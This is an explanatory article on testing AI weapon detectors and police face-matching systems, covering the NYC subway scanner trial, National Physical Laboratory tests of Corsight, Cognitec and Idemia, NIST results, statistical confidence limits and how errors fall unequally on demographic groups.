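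Published research offers buyers little help. In February 2026, Undark reported that there appeared to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detection works, in schools or elsewhere. It also described a 2024 review in which researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil went through about 10,500 papers and identified only 13 on computer vision algorithms for schools and other public spaces. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. The products may be better than their critics think, but without independent studies, a buyer has to rely on the supplier's tests or run its own.

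A supplier may offer a certificate as further proof, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage their AI work. The auditor checks whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility, documents how it tests its systems and corrects problems. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, and the auditor does not measure how often a detector finds a gun, so a certified company can sell an inaccurate detector. The certificate is still useful because a company that follows the standard should have test records for its products. A buyer can ask for those records and check that the certificate covers the part of the company that develops the detector.

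### How many weapons and how many harmless people

Suppliers often quote large numbers that are not test results. Evolv says that the Express has screened over 3 billion people since 2019, and ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Nobody knows how many weapons either system missed. Evolv also told Army Times that about half of the contracts due for renewal in 2025 had already been renewed, but customers who never learn of a missed weapon have little reason to cancel.

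New York City's subway trial of the Express involved thousands of scans and still left the detection rate unknown. Police used the scanners at 20 stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the results from a four-sentence police statement:

| Result | Number |
|---|---:|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alerts | 118 |
| Knives found | 12 |
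| Guns found | 0 |

The police put the false alert rate at 4.29%, which is 118 false alerts divided by all scans. If all 12 knives set off alerts and count as correct detections, 12 of 130 alerts were correct, a precision of about 9%. The true figure could be lower. Under the NYPD policy in *Electromagnetic Weapons Detection System* (2024), the scanners were supposed to find firearms, and by that definition no alert was correct. Officers also searched bags by hand while the owners walked through the scanner, so they may have found some of the knives without its help. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that passengers may carry.

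The absence of guns is even harder to interpret. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun (an invented figure), even a perfect scanner would have found none in about three out of four trials of this size. Armed riders may also have avoided the scanners. The police policy barred anyone who refused a scan from the transit system, but *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* reported that riders could decline and go in through a different turnstile. Officers did not search the pockets of people who set off no alert, so nobody could know whether the scanners had missed any guns. Even so, one of Evolv's investors, the hedge fund Stoic Point Capital Management, praised the trial for having "zero guns pass thru".

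The fairly low false alert rate may itself be a bad sign. Donald Maye of IPVM told Sommerfeldt that because riders carry so many metal objects, the police may have kept the scanners at low sensitivity, which risks missing some weapons. Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, had told investors in March 2024 that he did not think subways were a good place for the technology. In February 2025, a police official told the City Council that the trial had ended and the scanners were no longer in use, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Status of NYPD's electromagnetic weapons detection systems* (2025).

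The Evolv settlement gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying. The FTC presumably thought these schools had already had a fair chance to find the scanners' faults. In a month of ordinary use, a school would see the false alarms but would learn little about how often the scanners missed weapons unless somebody carried test weapons through.

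The number of test weapons also matters. If a scanner finds ten out of ten, the buyer can be 95% confident only that its true detection rate is above 74%. That lower limit rises to 90% with 30 out of 30 and 95% with 59 out of 59. A single miss raises the number of attempts needed to support a 90% claim from about 30 to 46. The author calculated these figures on the assumption that each attempt is independent. A buyer would learn little about other guns or other ways of carrying them from thirty walks with the same pistol in the same pocket.

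### What the test left out

Omnilert told Undark that there were cameras at the scene of the Antioch High School shooting, but that the attacker did not brandish the gun "within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". A school may connect only some of its cameras to the detector, and Omnilert has since recommended turning detection on for every eligible camera where feasible.

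A detection rate measured on pictures of guns leaves out a miss like this, because there is no picture to count. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the guns its cameras capture, but only 40% of attackers show a gun to a connected camera before they fire. The school would get a warning in 38% of attacks. The 95% and 40% are invented, but a buyer can get some idea of the real figure for the second by walking the building with a map of the connected cameras.

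A test on stored pictures also doesn't measure how long an alert takes. According to Undark, suppliers of camera-based detection say it takes less than five seconds to go from capturing an image to sending officers. The Antioch attacker fired ten shots in 17 seconds. If he had drawn the gun in full view of a connected camera and fired at once, he could have fired about three shots before a five-second alert went out.

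Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the Antioch High School shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He alleges that the system had known limits related to camera placement and lighting, as NDTV reports. He contrasts these limits with Omnilert's advertising, in which, according to Futurism, the company promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". He also alleges that Omnilert toned down its website after the shooting. These are one side's allegations, and neither company had responded when NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies* appeared. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask for the greatest distance, the poorest light and the widest camera angle at which the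 supplier has tested its detector, and for the results under each.

Suppliers reply that no school should rely on a single product. Evolv told Undark that "nothing is perfect" and that security needs several layers, and Omnilert describes its software as one layer of a school's safety plan. This argument is reasonable, since a metal detector at the door can find a gun that no camera would see. But it only works if the school has those other layers, and Antioch had no metal detectors. According to the FTC, Evolv also promised 70% lower labour costs, but a school that saves money by cutting its door staff loses one of its layers. A school still needs to know which weapons the detector misses, and how often, to decide what the remaining layers must catch.

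## Measuring accuracy on recorded test data

Testers can run one product after another on the same recorded data. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's face matching software shows how much work this kind of testing takes, and how little evidence there can be behind a precise-looking error rate.

According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, police science bodies commissioned the test, not the supplier, and the results apply to one named version, Apollo 4. Both facts count in the test's favour.

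### How the laboratory built the test

The laboratory filmed the video in 2022 to test NEC's software. It recruited 401 people aged 12 to 76, most of them through agencies that supply actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. Each volunteer posed for a photograph in the style of a custody picture, with even light and a plain grey background. The volunteers then joined the crowd on streets where police were running live face matching. Each volunteer usually walked past the cameras ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each walk. The scans logged 3,988 walks. If the software raised no alert for a logged walk, the testers knew that it had missed someone.

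The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody images of some 116,000 other people, known as filler images, to make a long watchlist. If a volunteer with a custody record was already among them, a correct match to the old picture would look like a false alert. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the report on the NEC test, reports that the laboratory investigated six suspiciously high scores and removed four people from the filler set as a result.

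The laboratory ran the Corsight software on the video once with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist and once with the filler images alone. It set a low threshold of 35 and saved the scores, so it could later work out the results at every higher threshold. If both cameras caught the same walk, the laboratory counted it once.

The results exclude the other passers-by, an estimated 132,000 over the five days. Some of them may have had custody pictures in the filler set, and nobody knew which, so the testers could not have told a false alert from a correct one. The error rates are therefore based on fewer than 4,000 walks.

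### Detection and false alerts by threshold

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts | Volunteers who set them off | False alert rate, 180,000 images | Estimate for 18,000 images | Estimate for 1,800 images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
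| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | Below 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

The laboratory calculated a rate for each volunteer and averaged the rates. At threshold 55, the detection rate has a standard error, a measure of how far it may be off by chance, of 0.9 percentage points. The true rate for similar people on similar days is therefore probably between about 87.5% and 91%.

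The false alert rate at 55 is much less certain. The laboratory's averages for different groups of volunteers imply that one woman set off five of the seven false alerts, on half of her ten walks, and that two other people set off one each. Without her, the false alert rate would have been 0.05% instead of 0.17%, and the estimate for a list of 18,000 images 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 5,700. (These are the author's calculations.) The standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.43%, or about 1 in 2,300 with 18,000 images. That is still less than half the College of Policing's ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

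She is probably not an isolated case. At one threshold in the NEC test, one volunteer set off both false alerts. In a separate search of still photographs, one volunteer's pictures scored highly against five strangers. Mansfield could not find the reason, but noted that biometric systems often have a few people who are unusually prone to false matches. On a real street, a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 may mean that most people never set off a false alert while a few do so repeatedly.

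Both tests used the same video, so they also allow a fair comparison between the two products. At a threshold of 0.6, NEC's software detected 89% of walks and raised 12 false alerts. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software detected 89.3% and raised seven. With so few false alerts, the difference between seven and 12 could easily be due to chance.

NEC's 89% came from a second run of the London video. In the first run, the software detected 85% of walks overall and raised ten false alerts. The laboratory then loosened the face-detection settings and ran the video again. Mansfield published both results. Settings that testers adjust on the test recordings may suit those recordings better than they suit another street, so a buyer should ask for results from settings that the testers fixed before they saw any scores.

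### Scaling the result to a shorter watchlist

The laboratory chose such a long watchlist to provoke enough false alerts to study, and then scaled the rate down.

Suppose each comparison between a passer-by and a stranger's picture has a small chance *q* of scoring above the threshold. With *N* pictures on the list, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, or roughly *Nq* when *Nq* is small. At threshold 55, *q* is about 1 in 100 million. A list with a tenth of the pictures should therefore produce a tenth of the false alerts. The detection rate hardly changes with list size, because an extra stranger on the list causes a miss only by scoring higher than the right person.

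Simple scaling assumes that the short list resembles a random sample of the long one. The filler set had equal numbers of men and women, but most police watchlists contain far more men. Since a man is more likely to resemble another man than a woman, male passers-by would set off more false alerts on such a watchlist than simple scaling predicts, and female passers-by would set off fewer. For the NEC test, Mansfield dealt with this by scaling each part of the filler set separately to match arrest figures. In the Corsight test, the laboratory simply divided by 10 and by 100.

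The watchlist pictures must also be similar in quality to those used in the test. At its default settings, the software rejected about 2,000 of the custody images supplied for the NEC test as too poor, for example because they showed a face from the side. The laboratory left them out because poor watchlist pictures had caused extra false alerts in earlier deployments. A force that fills gaps in its list with blurred pictures from social media can't rely on the scaled rates.

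Scaling also adds no evidence, because the rate of 1 in 57,000 comes from the same seven alerts in 3,988 walks. That rate is an average over many possible lists. If all five of the woman's false alerts came from one picture, a random list of 1,800 images would have only a 1% chance of including it. She would then probably never set off an alert, but if the picture were on the list, she would set one off on half her walks, as before.

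### What a test with no false alerts can show

At threshold 63 the software raised no false alerts, but how low a rate this demonstrates depends on the number of trials. If each of *n* independent trials has probability *p* of a false alert, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no false alerts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing at that confidence level that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if there are no false alerts, and about 47,000 if there is one.

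A sensible tester plans for more than the minimum number of trials. Suppose the buyer's limit is 1 false alert in 10,000 trials and the system's true rate is half that, 1 in 20,000. In 30,000 trials, the system would still have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alert and so failing to show that it meets the limit.

Independent trials are harder to collect than they seem. Ten walks by one person on one day, in the same clothes and light, provide less evidence about strangers in general than one walk each by ten people. The laboratory's 3,988 walks could count as anywhere from 401 to 3,988 independent trials. The table applies the rule to threshold 63 using both counts, and the author calculated the limits.

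| What counts as one trial | Trials | Upper limit, 180,000 images | Upper limit, 18,000 images | Upper limit, 1,800 images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One walk | 3,988 | 1 in 1,330 | 1 in 13,300 | 1 in 133,000 |
| One person | 401 | 1 in 134 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 13,400 |

The second row is pessimistic, because it allows for people who set off a false alert on every walk. The standard error at threshold 55 gives a rough compromise. It was about twice what it would have been with independent walks, so the 3,988 walks are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, which gives a limit of about 1 in 3,500 for 18,000 images.

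None of these limits is as low as the "< 1 in 20,000" that the laboratory gives for 18,000 images at threshold 63. That figure equals the rate the laboratory observed at threshold 60, where there were two false alerts, and raising the threshold cannot add false alerts. It is a reasonable best guess, since the rate would be near 1 in 28,000 at threshold 63 if it kept halving with every 3.5 points. But the test does not prove that the rate is below 1 in 20,000. Proof at 95% confidence would take about 6,000 independent walks without a false alert, even with the long watchlist.

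A future test with about the same number of walks would justify the limits in the first row if 4,000 people each walked once.

The laboratory also acknowledged that it did not correct for running multiple significance tests. At threshold 55 it ran nine, comparing groups of people and days of filming. Each had a 5% chance of finding a difference where none existed, so nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one such mistake. Correcting for this makes real differences harder to find, which is a fair reason for caution. The variation in detection between filming days would remain significant even after a strict correction. The seven false alerts at this threshold are too few to compare by ethnicity or sex, with or without a correction.

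### What the recordings leave out

The 89.3% detection rate covers only people who walked through the right area without looking down at their phones. If a hypothetical one in five wanted people looked down and the software missed them all, the rate would fall to 71%. That drop alone would not explain why the Cambridge trial in Essex found only about half of the people on its watchlist.

The reference photographs were taken on the same day as the walks, so the laboratory could not measure how much detection falls when the photographs are older. Mansfield pointed out that the filler set includes people whom the police had photographed on more than one occasion, so a tester could use those pictures to study ageing without recruiting anyone.

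The recordings were made only on sunny days, so the results don't show how well the software works in rain, at dusk or on people in winter hats, but they do provide some evidence on crowding. NEC's software detected 91% of walks when up to 70 people a minute were coming towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it detected 91% of walks by people taller than 170 cm but only 77% of those by shorter people, probably because the crowd hid shorter people's faces. A force that plans to watch a packed station entrance should therefore expect to miss more people than the average suggests.

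Unlike in live use, the laboratory ran the software on saved, compressed video, and Mansfield noted that the visible flaws from compression may have reduced accuracy. This probably did not cancel out the advantage of sunshine and fresh photographs, though no one has measured the net effect.

### How face algorithms do in the American tests

NIST, the American standards institute, runs the best-known public tests of face search. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on secret pictures so that nobody can tune a product to the test. In a one-to-many test, the algorithm compares each face with a whole database. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its own ranking in August, saying that it had come first in most of the latest scenarios, including those with police mugshots.

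The best algorithms have very low error rates. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page from the developer Neurotechnology, reports that the best algorithm missed 0.12% of people in a database of 12 million mugshots, at a false alert rate of 0.3%. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65%. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% in July 2024, at a false alert rate of 0.1%.

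Corsight's software missed 10.7% of walks at threshold 55, about 90 times the best miss rate on mugshots, even though its list was only 1/67 as long. Much of that gap must come from differences in the pictures, because people stand still and face the camera for a mugshot, and nobody walks in front of them.

In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the scientists who run the NIST tests, listed the conditions under which a face search will succeed "100% of the time". The algorithm must be a recent, leading one, and the person must be in the database. The stored picture must be no more than "X years old", though he did not specify X. The image must be unmanipulated and have only limited quality problems. Even then, twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks were among the exceptions he listed. Live matching on a street often fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

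At error rates this low, mistakes in the test data begin to affect the results. Grother traced high scores between supposedly different people partly to twins and siblings and partly to records that list one person under two identities. In the second case, the wrong label causes a correct match to be counted as an error. Mansfield's checks of the filler images were meant to prevent the same problem.

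A buyer should look for results at a set threshold, which NIST recommends for automated uses in which false alerts must be rare. Rankings without a threshold suit investigators who search for a suspect after a crime. The algorithm's date also matters, because a supplier may quote its newest algorithm's score while the customer runs an older one. In an example from Grother, algorithms from 2024 and 2025 strongly matched two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. Comparing results from different years also needs care, because NIST closed its face tests until September 2025 to update its computers and bring in new data, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

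NIST's video test is closer to live matching. Eleven developers took part in 2024, including Corsight, NEC and Cognitec. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best results with those from 2015 on the same footage. For each setting, NIST fixed the number of false alerts and counted the misses.

| Footage | People in the database | Hours of video | False alerts | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
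|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 0.8 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| News video of celebrities | 935 | 12 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The progress is real, but the rows are not comparable with each other. The arena's 3% is not clearly better than the concourse's 5%, because the arena's database was a hundredth of the size and its algorithm raised 200 false alerts. If those alerts came from all 133 hours of video, the rate was about 1.5 an hour. By the scaling rule, a list of 18,000 would produce about 56 an hour, more than most teams could check. The zeros are also uncertain. The boarding gate footage shows 250 actors, so even if the best algorithm missed none of them, its true miss rate could be as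 high as 1.2%.

These are also the best results in each setting, and Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm matters. A buyer needs the figures for the algorithm being offered, at a false alert rate the buyer's staff could handle.

### Estimating failures that testing has not yet revealed

A system can also fail in ways its testers have never seen. Testers can estimate the chance of a new kind of failure with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for counting animal species. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. Suppose testers stage 2,000 walks with a gun past school cameras and sort the misses by cause. If four causes, such as a reflection in a glass door, each occurred only once, the chance that the next walk reveals a new cause is about 4 in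 2,000, or 0.2%.

The usual confidence limits for this estimate assume that the testers fixed the number of trials in advance. In practice, testers look at the results as they go and are tempted to stop when the number looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the testers look.

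Their method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some value *u*. Each trial without a new type of failure multiplies the money by 1 + *λu*, where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. Each trial with one shrinks the money, multiplying it by 1 − *λ*(1 − *u*). If the true chance were *u* or higher throughout, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Once the money reaches £20, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the chance has fallen below *u*. With the largest bets and no new types of failure, this takes about 3/*u* trials, which matches the 3/*n* rule. But a single new type of failure would then take nearly all the money, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points.

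The method was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 types. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated tests, the limit stayed above the true chance throughout, against a target of 95%. Getting the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Using a cheap automatic labeller and verifying only some of its answers cut the number of verified labels to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. A school could not stage thousands of walks with a gun for such a modest assurance, but a supplier with a large library of recordings might be able to run that many tests.

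The limit holds only if the trials resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Testers can give extra weight to rainy days if they recorded a few, but not if they filmed only in sunshine. The method also does not account for how much harm a failure does, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A 0.2% chance of a new type of failure could mean mistaking another umbrella for a rifle, or missing a gunman.

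## Testing whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

A system can meet its false alert limit on average and still exceed it for one group of people. Most of the published evidence concerns face matching, where the problem starts with a false match, which is a score above the threshold for pictures of two different people.

### Why false matches concentrate in some groups

A face model learns from its training pictures which features tell people apart. If few of those pictures show Black women, the model may not learn to distinguish them well, and may give two strangers a high similarity score. This explanation is plausible, but developers seldom disclose their training data, so outside testers can usually measure a difference between groups but not prove its cause. General progress in face recognition does not reliably remove the difference. In NIST's September results for one-to-one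 matching, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, the leading algorithms had changed but the gaps between groups remained (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

Image quality can also affect groups unequally. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright street may record too little detail in dark skin. Blur removes the small differences that distinguish similar faces.

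The make-up of the watchlist affects false matches by ethnicity as well as by sex. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's search software, most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the picture. The test database held about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. If its make-up had followed police arrest figures, Black women's share would have fallen from 17% to 1%, and white men's would have risen to 69%. The author calculates that, if the software confused people only within their own group, Black women's false alert rate would then have dropped to about a sixteenth of its level and white men's would have quadrupled. A tester therefore needs a balanced database to compare an algorithm's error rates across groups, and the force's own watchlist to predict whom officers will wrongly stop.

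### The Cognitec test

British police use the Cognitec algorithm to search the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, according to the government's *Summary* of the test (December 2025).

The laboratory used still photographs of the 401 volunteers from the Corsight test, including 111 Black, 98 Asian and 168 white people. The photographs were selfies and other phone or camera pictures, and nearly all showed the face clearly. To count false matches, the laboratory ran 3,914 searches against about 180,000 images, none of which showed the person being searched for. The table gives the share of these searches that returned a stranger.

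| Group | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.80, the gap between white people and the other two groups was statistically significant at the 5% level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Black and Asian people was not statistically significant. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

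Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that at some settings the system produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate at a setting of 0.80 comes from a single volunteer. At 0.75, where there were more false matches, the ratio was about 12. At 0.70 it fell to about five, even though the gap in percentage points was widest there. A buyer should decide before the test whether it will use the ratio or the percentage-point gap.

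The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. The *Summary* says that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the test, it did so in 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police probably use about 0.80 or lower, or no threshold at all. The bias seems to arise in everyday police searches, although the *Summary* describes it as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so false matches should be more common in police searches than in the test.

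According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. If the police made a similar change, either many of the matches they lost had been wrong, or their pictures are much lower in quality than the laboratory's. Tracing a sample of the lost matches would help to show which.

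Inspectors later could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The Home Office had received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard of the bias only about a week before the results were published, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called disappointing. A buyer can avoid such a delay by agreeing before the test who will see the results and when.

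### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's and plans to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Idemia's algorithm performed far better than Cognitec's on the same photographs. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), correct matches scored at least 3,981 and strangers scored at most 3,051. Any threshold between those scores found everyone and produced no false matches, so error rates did not differ between groups.

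That gap may narrow in police use. Between thresholds of 1,860 and 2,343, the false alert rate halved about every 145 points. If it kept falling at that pace, about one in every 250 searches of 19 million images for someone not in the database would return a stranger at a threshold of 3,500. This estimate is the author's extrapolation well beyond the data. Poor pictures could also narrow the gap by lowering the scores of correct matches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review in Scotland found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face matching.

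Outside the gap, at a threshold of 2,010, the false alert rate was 6.6% for Black people (9.1% for Black women), 6.3% for Asian people and 3.5% for white people. None of these ethnic differences was statistically significant. The test therefore gives good evidence that the Idemia algorithm is a large improvement, but not that it would treat groups equally with blurred pictures and a much larger database.

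### Corsight's results by group

Essex Police had paused its use of Corsight's live matching software over possible accuracy and bias problems, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports. The National Physical Laboratory's test of that software gave these results with 180,000 images on the watchlist:

| Group | Volunteers | False alert rate at 40 | False alert rate at 55 | Detection rate at 55 |
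|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black women | 60 | 10.24% | 0.83% | 87.8% |
| Black men | 51 | 3.14% | 0.20% | 94.3% |
| Asian women | 53 | 4.34% | 0% | 89.2% |
| Asian men | 45 | 2.00% | 0.22% | 92.4% |
| White women | 82 | 0.24% | 0% | 88.8% |
| White men | 86 | 0.35% | 0% | 86.5% |

The differences in false alerts by ethnicity, sex and age were all significant at threshold 40, and none was significant at 55. But the seven false alerts at 55 came from only three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man.

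Suppose a tester counts the people affected and compares Black volunteers with everyone else. If only three people were affected, the difference would be significant only if all three were Black. Even if Black people were ten times as likely as others to set off false alerts, all three would be Black in only about half of such tests (author's calculation). Finding no significant difference at a threshold of 55 therefore doesn't rule out a serious bias. Black women also had the highest rate at every lower threshold the laboratory reported, but these results are not independent, since any score above 55 is also above 40.

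### When the laboratory calls a system equitable

The laboratory considers a system equitable unless a difference between groups is both statistically significant and consequential for the people affected. In the Corsight test, it treated a difference as consequential if the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people. At threshold 50, the software failed with 18,000 images, where the false alert rate for Black women scales to 1 in 375, but passed with 1,800 images, where it scales to 1 in 3,750.

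A difference between groups should be statistically significant before it counts against a system, because chance makes any two groups differ a little and a demand for identical results would fail every system. The difference should also be large enough to matter, because a very large test could find a significant difference between one false alert in a million and two in a million, which would hardly matter in practice. The laboratory recruited 401 people because a smaller number would have made real differences harder to find.

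A tester who cared less about accuracy could exploit the first condition by using a smaller sample, which makes it easier to pass. With one volunteer in each group, no difference could count. In the Cognitec test at 0.80, the false alert rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men came from 60 women and 51 men. If 15 women and 13 men had produced the same rates with the same spread, the standard errors would have doubled. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance would have risen from less than 0.1% to about 9%, and the difference would no longer have counted.

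The Idemia result at 2,010 was close to the line. Chance would produce ethnic differences that large about 8.8% of the time, so they passed as not significant. With about 500 volunteers instead of 401, the same rates would have failed. (These are the author's calculations.)

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces a law on police face matching, and Biometric Update reports that forces will have to show evidence from independent tests that their systems are not biased. If finding no statistically significant difference between groups is enough, a force could satisfy the law with a test too small to detect one.

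### Setting a limit for each group

A buyer can instead require the upper confidence bound on each group's false alert rate to be within the false alert limit. The supplier then has to show that the system meets that limit for every group, which is harder to do with a small test.

The table applies this to Corsight at threshold 55. The author calculated the 95% upper limits from the number of false alerts in each group, assuming ten walks per volunteer.

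| Group | False alerts | Upper limit, 18,000 images | Upper limit, 1,800 images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black women | 5 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Black men | 1 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Asian women | 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Asian men | 1 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| White women | 0 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 27,000 |
| White men | 0 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 29,000 |

With 18,000 images, the software passed the laboratory's rule at this threshold. It would fail the stricter rule, because the limits for Black women and Asian men are above 1 in 1,000. With 1,800 images, closer to the length of the Essex watchlists, every group would pass. Counting people instead of walks would raise these limits by up to ten times.

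A good system can fail the stricter rule because too few volunteers took part in the test. If the buyer demanded a false alert rate of 1 in 20,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 images, as in the shopping-street example, the system would pass only for the two white groups. It would fail for Asian women even though none of them set off a false alert, because 53 volunteers are too few. To pass, the system would need about 600 independent walks per group with no false alerts against the long watchlist. Recruiting that many people would be expensive, but a supplier that sells to many forces could share the cost among them.

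A limit for each group still allows one group to have far more false alerts than another, as long as both stay below it. A buyer should therefore also compare groups at a low threshold, where there are enough false alerts to reveal a difference, and ask the supplier to explain any large one. For example, a police force would have reason to ask Corsight about the difference in its results at a threshold of 40, even if the force never uses a threshold below 55.

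### Who bears false alerts and misses

In live matching, a false alert affects the passer-by. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified, says officers detained him for 30 minutes, according to Wilding and Boffey. A false alert can also affect the person on the watchlist, because the police may record that person as having been somewhere they never went.

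In a search of stored images, a false match mainly affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect. Big Brother Watch cites Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours. Who appears on the list of possible matches depends partly on whose pictures the police search for. The laboratory reweighted its Cognitec searches at a threshold of 0.70 to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested. Black women made up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, while white men made up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those candidates. The calculation still used the balanced database, so the figures for the real database would differ.

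If the software misses more wanted people from one group, the police will catch fewer of them for the same offences. In the Corsight test, at a setting of 55, the software detected 94% of walks by Black men and 86% of those by white men. The differences between groups were not significant, and part of the gap may be because more Black volunteers attended on the filming day with the best detection.

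By contrast, at a threshold of 0.90, where no group had false matches, Cognitec's detection rate was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people, and these differences were significant. Raising the threshold had removed the unequal false matches but left the software worst at finding Black people, including any missing people whose families wanted them found.

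## Running a trial at the site

A site trial tests the whole system where it will run, including the cameras, the light and the crowd. The recordings behind the Corsight results came from London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, but Essex Police use the software from their own vans, in Essex towns, all year round. University of Cambridge researchers ran a site trial in Chelmsford in February 2025. At a threshold of 55, the system found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. The same threshold gives 89% detection on the recordings.

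### Sending known people past the cameras

Testers put known people, called seeded targets, on the watchlist and send them through the crowd during normal operation. The testers log every walk each target makes.

Whether the log is reliable depends on small practical details. When the National Physical Laboratory filmed its volunteers, it laid out a route that took at least a minute to complete, which helps to separate the alerts from successive walks. It asked the volunteers not to bunch into one large group and suggested they walk in pairs and chat.

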